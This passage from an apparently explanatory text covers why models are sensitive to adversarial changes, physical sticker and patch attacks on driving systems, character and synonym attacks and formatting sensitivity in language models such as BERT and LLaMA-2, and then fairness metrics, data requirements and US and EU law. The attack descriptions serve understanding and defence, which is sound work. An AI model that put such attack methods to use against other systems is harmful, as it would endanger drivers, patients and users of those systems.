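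The search could in principle get stuck on a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found the final losses were nearly the same every time. They concluded that the method finds about the worst change any gradient-based search would find, but did not rule out rare changes that are worse.

All of this assumes that the attacker can see inside the model, but an outsider can often train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the real target. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest this works because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. When their neural network and the linear-style classifier both got an altered digit wrong, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

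The success of an attack that takes so little computation is good evidence that near-linearity matters. But near-linearity can't be the whole explanation, since Mądry and colleagues also found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which wouldn't happen in a linear model.

### Fragile features in the training data

Another explanation starts from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call any measurable pattern in the input a feature. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

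E[y × f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Dog ears are a useful and robust feature for recognizing dogs. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs may be useful but fragile, because an attacker can erase or reverse it without anyone noticing. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so a model will learn both.

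Ilyas and colleagues tested this by slightly altering each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the picture with that class, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". If the alterations were meaningless noise, a new network trained on these pictures should do no better than guessing, which is 10%. It classified 63.3% of the original, unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, they changed all pictures of the same class, such as dogs, to the same wrong class, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7%.

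The fragile patterns therefore carry real information about the classes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

Adversarial sensitivity therefore comes partly from the training data, which makes it similar to bias. A lending model that relies on postcode and an image model that relies on a faint texture have both learned a real correlation that people would not want them to use. Collecting more data from the same source would strengthen the correlation in both cases.

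It's less clear that cleaning the data would solve the problem. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by an already robust model, and found that ordinary training then produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues did the same, their network classified 42.2% of attacked images correctly at a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a normal network. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained with adversarial examples.

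Crawford and colleagues also found adversarial examples that the theory does not cover. They checked whether an image altered to fool one network also changed the outputs of four others, identical except for their random starting parameters. If the other outputs hardly changed, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the first network, which they call an adversarial bug. By their loosest cut-off, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 but only 0.2% at 8/255. So the smallest attacks mostly exploit quirks of one model, while larger ones mostly exploit the fragile features that models share, which fits the finding that many attacks on one model also fool others.

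Researchers disagree about how real these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the features become much less useful when a model learns by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of images. This suggests that they are partly shortcuts specific to learning from labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the features are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

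A newer explanation is that networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, three concepts in a flat plane can point in directions 120 degrees apart, so increasing one by 1 reduces the reading for each of the other two by 0.5. An attacker can exploit this interference by making small changes to many unrelated concepts, each of which shifts the target concept a little. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from this geometry. The attacks found by gradient search matched it closely. As the networks' internal arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient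 but not necessary for adversarial sensitivity, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) likewise calls it at least one cause.

### The argument from geometry

If high-dimensional space itself made models sensitive to tiny changes, no training method or data could remove that sensitivity. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task with no fragile features. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that marks a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model has to classify which sphere the point is on. The trained network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a search along the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from a typical point. The closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

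Suppose a model gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, and all of its errors sit together in a cap around the north pole. In 500 dimensions, nearly every point on the sphere lies close to the equator, typically at a height of about 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap that holds 1% of all points therefore starts at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10, so a typical point is about 0.10 away from an error. Spreading the errors out would bring them closer. With 150,528 dimensions, the distance would be 0.006.

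Gilmer and colleagues proved that this limit applies to any model on this task, so the only way to move errors much further away is to make far fewer of them. However, a network whose form suited the task learned to separate the spheres without any error when it had unlimited training data.

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. One well-known theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, allows for this with a number U, which is the highest density that a class of images reaches compared with an even spread. The chance that an image is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε (here the ordinary straight-line distance) is at least

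1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

For colour images of 96 by 96 pixels and a typical change of 1% per value, ε is about 1.66 and the formula becomes 1 − U × 0.000016. If U is small, nearly every image is vulnerable. But *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the space real classes occupy. For photographs of vegetable seeds, its figures imply a volume so small that U is more than 10^34,000. The formula then gives a number far below zero, which is uninformative. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) had already proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny volume like this. The classes must also lie far enough apart.

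So the theorem does not rule out robust image classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, interprets this family of results as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. For one network on the seed photographs, the average squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images was one-tenth as large at 400 by 400 pixels as at 64 by 64. They leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

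The explanations are compatible. The evidence for fragile features is the most direct, because Ilyas and colleagues changed the data and correctly predicted what a new network would learn from it. The geometric explanation is the weakest for failures on real images, because its theorems rest on assumptions that don't hold for those images.

### Changes of wording and spelling

Attackers can make language models fail at ordinary tasks by changing letters or words in a text while trying to preserve its meaning. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tested a version of the language model BERT that judges whether a film review is positive, and found that changing one well-chosen character per review cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2020) reports that replacing about 6% of the words in longer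 reviews with near-synonyms cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%.

The second result needs caution because Morris and colleagues found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that the replacements in this kind of attack often changed the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. With stricter rules about what counts as the same meaning, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. A limit on brightness changes is a reasonable way to keep two images looking the same, but there is no similarly simple measure for sentences.

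BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. Larger models cope better with spelling mistakes but can still react to details that carry no meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues varied only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing, capital letters and colons, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces or hesitant wording to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The four models they tested became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage the problem at home. The changes resemble what a worried patient, or one writing in a second language, might type, and nobody had optimised them against the models.

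### Signs, cameras and cars

An attacker who can edit an image file controls every pixel. To fool a car, an attacker has to place something in view of a camera as distance, angle and lighting change, and a change of 8/255 would be lost under those conditions. Physical attacks therefore mostly use stickers or printed patches, which are plainly visible and "tiny" only in the area they cover. They are still adversarial in the sense that a computer has optimised the pattern.

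Lighting alone can decide whether such an attack works. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, in the driving simulator CARLA, a patch on the road made a driving program stop the car, but only if the attackers had allowed for lighting when they designed the patch. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) covers patches meant to hide cars from an overhead camera. The most effective patches in digital tests lay around the car, but when patches were printed and filmed outdoors, those on the car generally did better, so a digital test can't be relied on to identify the best attack.

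Some recent results are still worrying. *Off the Rails* (2026) added simulated patches to recorded drives and measured how often planning software would come dangerously close to a collision. The rate rose from 4.9% to 22.8% for one planner, DiffusionDrive, but changed little for another, GTRS-Dense. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), attackers chose which way a real driving platform steered by showing it patches on a phone screen. Without a patch, its average steering angle was within 1.5 degrees of straight ahead. In one of two test environments, the "left" patch changed the average to −20.5 degrees and the "right" patch changed it to +13.1 degrees.

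The best evidence about commercial cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They put published sticker attacks on stop signs and 25 mph signs and drove up to them in four car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using public AI models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The stickers worked about as well as originally reported, or better, on the AI models used in those papers, so poor copying does not explain the difference.

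Wang and colleagues trace much of the gap to a design choice. Once one of these cars has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. To hide a stop sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. If it succeeds 90% of the time and the car gets 20 independent chances, the sign stays hidden in only 0.9^20, or about 12%, of approaches. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but the car's memory still makes hiding a sign harder. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. With 20 independent chances, even a 10% success rate per chance would fool the car in about 88% of approaches.

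Other parts of a vehicle can also compensate for errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks that made a detector miss its targets more than 70% of the time could have no effect on the complete driving system. It also cites an attack by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react. These findings give some support to Seshia and colleagues' advice to specify the behaviour of the whole car.

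Medical images are easier to attack than road signs because they reach the model as files. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson and colleagues used projected gradient descent to attack classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. With full access to the models, they could make the classifiers mislabel practically every image. This was a laboratory test, and a real attacker would have to alter the file between the scanner and the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that a clinic might be able to do this when it sends images to an insurer to justify a payment.

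### Does any of this matter in practice?

Many researchers doubt that such tiny changes lead to much harm in practice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues point out that few real attackers have any reason to keep their changes invisible. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial machine-learning detector and found that the attackers had used crude tricks, such as blurring or cropping company logos. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that many organisations face so little risk, or have such good alternatives, that a robust model isn't worthwhile.

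No well-documented accident or injury has come from an invisible adversarial change outside a laboratory. After more than a decade of publicity, this is some evidence that such harm is rare, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a misclassification caused by an attacker looks much like any other unexplained error. Investigators would also need the exact input to tell them apart, and many systems do not keep it.

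Defenders of the research reply that attacks can reveal weaknesses that accidents can also trigger. Shafique and colleagues separate security, where there is an attacker, from reliability, where noise and the environment cause the damage, and the defenders claim that worst-case tests are useful for both. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to speed up. Dirt or peeling paint could make a similar mark.

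The argument holds for changes of that kind but is weak for invisible ones. In the linear example, random noise more than three times the size of the attacker's budget would typically move the score by about 0.055, and the cat classification had a margin of 0.5. Random noise from a camera's sensor will not happen to line up with the one direction that matters. Resistance to noise can be nearly unrelated to resistance to attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly altered digits, the error rate under attack was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training.

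How much an engineer should worry therefore depends on who supplies the input. Spam filters, malware scanners and insurers' image checkers receive files from people who gain if the system fails, and who can edit every byte and try again. Odd lighting and damaged signs affect a car's camera far more often than sabotage does, so tests with realistic changes to whole scenes are likely to find more of the failures that will occur on the road. A model that reads patients' messages has to handle typing errors every day, though it may never be attacked.

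## How can fairness and data quality be written as requirements that can be checked?

Fairness requirements are often untestable as first written. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) quotes a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Developers can't tell from this what to measure, and taken literally it would stop the lender from looking at income. Nguyen and colleagues define a fairness requirement as an explicit, verifiable statement that depends on context. Writing such a statement takes several decisions, most of which are not technical.

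### From a good intention to a testable sentence

Suppose a company uses a model to either invite job applicants to an interview or reject them. The draft requirement reads, "The model shall treat applicants fairly."

The company first has to name the population, such as people who apply online for call-centre jobs in Britain, because error rates measured on applicants for graduate jobs might not hold for call-centre applicants.

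The company then has to list the groups. Sex and ethnicity are obvious choices, but combinations of them can matter too, as *Gender Shades* showed for darker-skinned women. The company also needs a source of data on group membership, such as a voluntary equality form that is kept out of the model's input.

The metric is the quantity to compare. Here it could be the share of qualified applicants whom the model invites, which requires a definition of "qualified" that doesn't rely on the company's past hiring decisions.

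A threshold sets the largest acceptable gap between groups. Since a model that rejects everyone has no gap, the company should also set a minimum rate for every group.

The requirement also needs a sample size and a rule for handling uncertainty. If the rule is "no statistically significant gap", a team can pass more easily by collecting less data. Requiring the whole margin of error to lie within the limit prevents this, because a team with little data will fail.

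Finally, a named person has to measure the result and have the power to act on it. The requirement might then read:

> The model that screens online applications for call-centre jobs in Britain shall invite at least 80% of qualified applicants in each group. These rates shall differ by no more than 5 percentage points between women and men, and between any two ethnic groups. The groups are women, men and the five ethnic categories on the equality form. An applicant is qualified if two trained reviewers, reading the application without the name, both find that it meets the published criteria. The head of recruitment shall measure the rates on at least 2,000 qualified applicants per group before each new version goes live and every six months afterwards, and shall withdraw the model if the 95% confidence interval for any gap extends beyond 5 points.

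With 2,000 people per group, the margin of error on a gap is about 2.5 points, so the measured gap would have to stay below roughly 2.5 points to meet a 5-point limit. A firm with 300 applicants a year could not measure the gap that precisely. It would have to accept a wider limit, pool several years of data or rely on tests by the model's vendor. The 5-point limit has no scientific basis. It reflects how much inequality the company is prepared to accept, and writing it down at least lets people dispute it.

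### Four ways to compare groups

G is an applicant's group, Y = 1 if the applicant is qualified, and Ŷ = 1 if the model invites them. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that the model invites.

Demographic parity requires the same invitation rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Equal opportunity requires the same invitation rate among qualified applicants, which is the true positive rate:

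P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Equalised odds adds the same condition for unqualified applicants, whose invitation rate is the false positive rate (FPR):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Predictive parity requires that the same share of invited applicants be qualified. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV):

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

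Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds under those names in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 500 are qualified in group a and 300 in group b. The model invites 583 people from group a, 350 of them qualified, and 350 from group b, 210 of them qualified.

| Measure | Group a | Group b | Result |
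|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation rate, all applicants | 58% | 35% | Fails demographic parity |
| Invitation rate, qualified applicants | 70% | 70% | Meets equal opportunity |
| Invitation rate, unqualified applicants | 47% | 20% | Fails equalised odds |
| Share of invited applicants who are qualified | 60% | 60% | Meets predictive parity |

A vendor could truthfully describe this model as fair, and a critic could truthfully describe it as unfair, using the same 2,000 applications.

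A fairness requirement should include the formula for its measure, because the names of measures are unreliable. Most writers use "statistical parity" as another name for demographic parity. Boufaied and colleagues do so in their introduction, but later describe the two as separate measures that are unlikely to both hold at once.

### Why the metrics conflict

The mixed result in the table does not come from careless design. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the error rates depend on one another through the base rate p, which here is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified:

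FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the model rejects. The formula follows from counting the applicants invited from a group of n. The model invites (1 − FNR) × p × n qualified applicants and, for each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. The false positive rate is the number of unqualified applicants invited divided by the number of unqualified applicants in the group, (1 − p) × n.

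With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, base rates of 50% and 30% force these values:

Group a: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 47%

Group b: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 20%

If the company required a false positive rate of 20% in both groups while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the model would have to reject 70% of the qualified applicants in group a, instead of 30%.

Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica reported on its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people as higher risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that label did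 reoffend. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, while Northpointe was comparing PPVs. Police had rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants within two years. With base rates that far apart, the program could not have had equal PPVs, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates all at once.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), for programs that output a probability. Suppose the scores are calibrated, meaning that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out positive, and so on for every score. A group's average score then equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who turn out positive and y the average score of everyone else, and suppose that x and y are the same in both groups. For each group,

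p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and therefore p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

If x = 1 and y = 0, the predictions are perfect and the equation holds for any p. Otherwise only one value of p satisfies it, so the two groups must have the same base rate. Either perfect prediction or equal base rates is enough, although Nguyen and colleagues say the theorem requires both a perfect algorithm and identical groups.

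These results rule out exact equality, but a tolerance can help when base rates are close. With base rates of 50% and 48%, the same PPV and FNR give false positive rates of 47% and 43%, which are within a 5-point limit. Engineers should therefore estimate base rates before setting several limits at once, or they may write a requirement that no achievable model can meet.

### Choosing a metric

The choice depends mainly on which mistakes do the most harm and on whether anyone can measure Y honestly.

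Demographic parity does not use Y, which makes it attractive when the only labels are past decisions that were themselves discriminatory, as at St George's medical school. A company can also check it as soon as the model has made its decisions. But a model could pick qualified people from one group and random people from the other and still pass, while a perfect model would fail wherever the base rates differ. Supporters reply with a moral argument that no measurement of the model can settle: the difference in base rates may come from unequal schooling or earlier discrimination, which an employer should not pass on.

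Equal opportunity suits decisions where wrongly missing someone is the main harm, such as cancer screening or hiring. Checking it requires the outcome Y for people the model rejected, which ordinary records often lack. It also carries over any fault in the label, such as the use of cost as a proxy for health need in the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

There is a case for equalised odds where a false alarm also does serious harm, as in pre-trial detention or fraud investigations. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group. Two groups can have different error rates even if every decision applies the same cut-off to a perfectly accurate estimate of each person's risk. Equalising the rates may then require different cut-offs for different groups, or deliberately worse decisions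 for one of them. Hardt and colleagues' proposed correction sometimes makes part of the decision at random.

Predictive parity matters most to the people who use the output. If a "high risk" label meant a 60% chance of reoffending for one racial group and 40% for another, a judge would have reason to interpret it differently by race. But a lender can meet this kind of requirement and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a lender that ignores applicants' incomes and assigns each applicant their neighbourhood's average risk. The scores are accurate on average, yet creditworthy people in poorer neighbourhoods cannot get loans.

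The COMPAS dispute was partly about whose perspective a fairness measure should reflect. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, whereas a judge looking at a risk label cares about how often that label is right. The data on reoffending were also doubtful, because an arrest is only a proxy for an offence, and police do not arrest offenders from every group equally often.

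For the call-centre model, equal opportunity is a reasonable choice because the reviewers' labels do not depend on past hiring. The company should still publish the other three measures. If one group's unqualified applicants get interviews more than twice as often as another's, as in the table, the company should investigate the cause.

### Requirements for the data

A limit on error rates does not tell the people who collect data what to deliver, so the data needs requirements of its own.

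Coverage requirements specify which groups and conditions must appear in the data and how often. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed an engineer in Ecuador whose American dataset did not match the local population, and whose model kept making mistakes on Black people. Another interviewee had data that came mostly from Hispanic people, and a third could not find images from her own region. A minimum count is usually more useful than a percentage, because a perfectly representative test set of 10,000 people contains only 200 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. To test more of them, the team would need to collect extra cases and weight the results when calculating overall accuracy. For a camera system, a coverage requirement might be at least 500 night images from each camera model.

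A label definition states what the label means, who assigns it and what happens when they disagree. For the call-centre model, the definition could rule out past hiring decisions as labels and require the two reviewers to agree on at least 90% of applications in every group. Lower agreement for one group would suggest that the criteria fit its members badly. High agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, since both reviewers may undervalue the same foreign qualification. If an instrument supplies the data, the requirement should limit its error in each group, measured against a more accurate method, such as the blood test for the pulse oximeters in Sjoding's study.

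Provenance is the record of where each item came from, when and why someone collected it, and what has happened to it since. One of the practitioners discovered that some of the images were AI-generated, and said "we didn't know that at the beginning". A simple requirement would be that every record states its source, its collection date and whether it is synthetic, and that the loading program rejects any record missing one of these.

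The best-known format for such information is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) and modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. It lists questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. The questions include whether the dataset identifies subpopulations and how they are distributed. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar document for models that includes test results by group.

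A datasheet describes data but does not set a minimum standard. A team could use a dataset even if its datasheet accurately reported that 2% of the examples are women. The datasheet becomes part of a requirement only when someone has written down which answers are acceptable.

### What practitioners do

Few teams seem to work this way. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for 26 to 60 minutes each. The practitioners' projects covered 23 countries. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts and did not mention fairness in the invitation, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

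Three of the 26 interviewees used explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied on ordinary performance scores instead, and 12 did little or no fairness evaluation. One AI researcher said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". Ten said their organisations did not officially document fairness requirements. One of the more precise requirements was that "the model shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". This specifies the conditions but sets no limit for "consistently".

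When fairness competed with performance, usability and deadlines, 16 practitioners left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four put it first. Sixteen also put new features ahead of fairness. A data science manager said fairness lost priority unless it was an explicit product requirement. A developer said his team had no such requirement and so had no trade-off to make. These two comments suggest that a written requirement can affect how teams spend their time, though the study did not test this.

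The counts can't be generalized to the industry because the 26 interviewees were volunteers, not a random sample. Several worked in fields such as wireless communication and remote sensing, where fairness between groups of people comes up less often, which may partly explain the low use of metrics. The researchers also gave a definition and an example to interviewees who did not know what fairness meant, so the study may overstate how well practitioners understood the term beforehand. The researchers conclude that the problems are common to all regions, but their evidence is weak because they interviewed only about one person per country.

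### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some data requirements compulsory for "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Article 10 of the Act requires developers of such systems to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, and their assumptions about what it measures. They must look for gaps in the data and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or other serious harm. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for its purpose. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

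Article 10 sets no fairness metric, threshold or sample size. A developer has to decide what "sufficiently representative" means and defend that decision to a regulator.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the dates changed because of delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

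Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties until someone significantly changes their design. A vendor could therefore start selling a CV-screening model in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The amendment also addresses a practical obstacle to fairness testing. EU data protection law generally forbids processing data on people's ethnicity without a specific legal ground. (This restriction does not cover sex or age.) The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a replaces that rule and extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. Article 4a already applies, so companies can start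 testing before the Article 10 duties begin, but it does not require these additional organisations to test.

To meet the conditions, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the data, control and record access, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to hire an outside auditor. Because of the deletion rule, a company that measures its model every six months may have to collect the data again each time.

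### American law and the four-fifths rule

Four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the call-centre example the ratio is 35/58.3, or 0.60, so the model would fail this test even though it meets equal opportunity and predictive parity.

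The four-fifths rule is a loose form of demographic parity. Because it uses a ratio, it allows smaller percentage-point gaps when selection rates are low. Selection rates of 2% and 1% fail, although they are only one point apart. Rates of 98% and 80% pass, even though the second group is rejected ten times as often as the first. Under the guidelines, agencies should also consider statistical significance and small sample sizes.

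Failing the test does not make a procedure illegal. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991, an employer can defend a procedure with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust candidates' test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, which rules out the simplest ways of equalising selection rates.

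The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases.

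On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on legal questions, told the EEOC that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department's summary, the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that a machine must meet the same legal test as any other screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

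The opinion does not change the statute. A lawyer interviewed by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, pointed out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, as the applicants suing Workday are doing. The EEOC may soon rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final decision to do so in November 2026, effective January 2027, although other agencies could keep their own interpretation. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

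The EEOC also proposes to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workforce. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, employers may still need such data under some state laws. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026, for example, bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.

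### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test automated hiring tools for bias no more than a year before using them. The auditor groups candidates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

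The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it. The audit also doesn't measure whether qualified applicants get equal treatment, because it uses no information about who is qualified.

Compliance appears weak. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and an employer may decide that its own tool falls outside it, so when no audit is published, an outsider can't tell whether one was required. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

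### Bias standards

Technical standards could supply some of the detail that the laws leave out, but the published documents mostly give guidance. The international report ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes ways to measure bias at every stage of a system's life, and CEN/CENELEC adopted it in Europe as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers how to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression models. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, stresses that it is a technical specification and not a full standard. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning, and the engineering association IEEE published a process standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003, in early 2025.

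The important document for the AI Act is a draft European standard, prEN 18283. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), with a draft date of November 2026. A separate European standard on the quality and governance of datasets is in preparation. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act.

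StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* reproduces the draft standard's scope, which includes bias that the developer and user do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If the final text keeps that approach, the company's own specification will largely determine which bias counts, and an assessor will have little to check if that specification is vague.

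To speed up overdue AI standards, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that these standards may skip the formal vote if the earlier consultation, open to all national members and stakeholders, has a positive outcome. In that case, the drafters will address any comments from the consultation only in the next version, so companies may start work under a standard with known, uncorrected problems.

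## How can robustness be written as a requirement that can be checked?

Like "The model shall treat applicants fairly", the statement "The system shall be robust" is too vague to test. To make it testable, engineers have to decide which changes to an input count, how large they may be, what must stay the same despite them, which inputs the requirement covers, and whether to assume that someone is choosing the changes deliberately.

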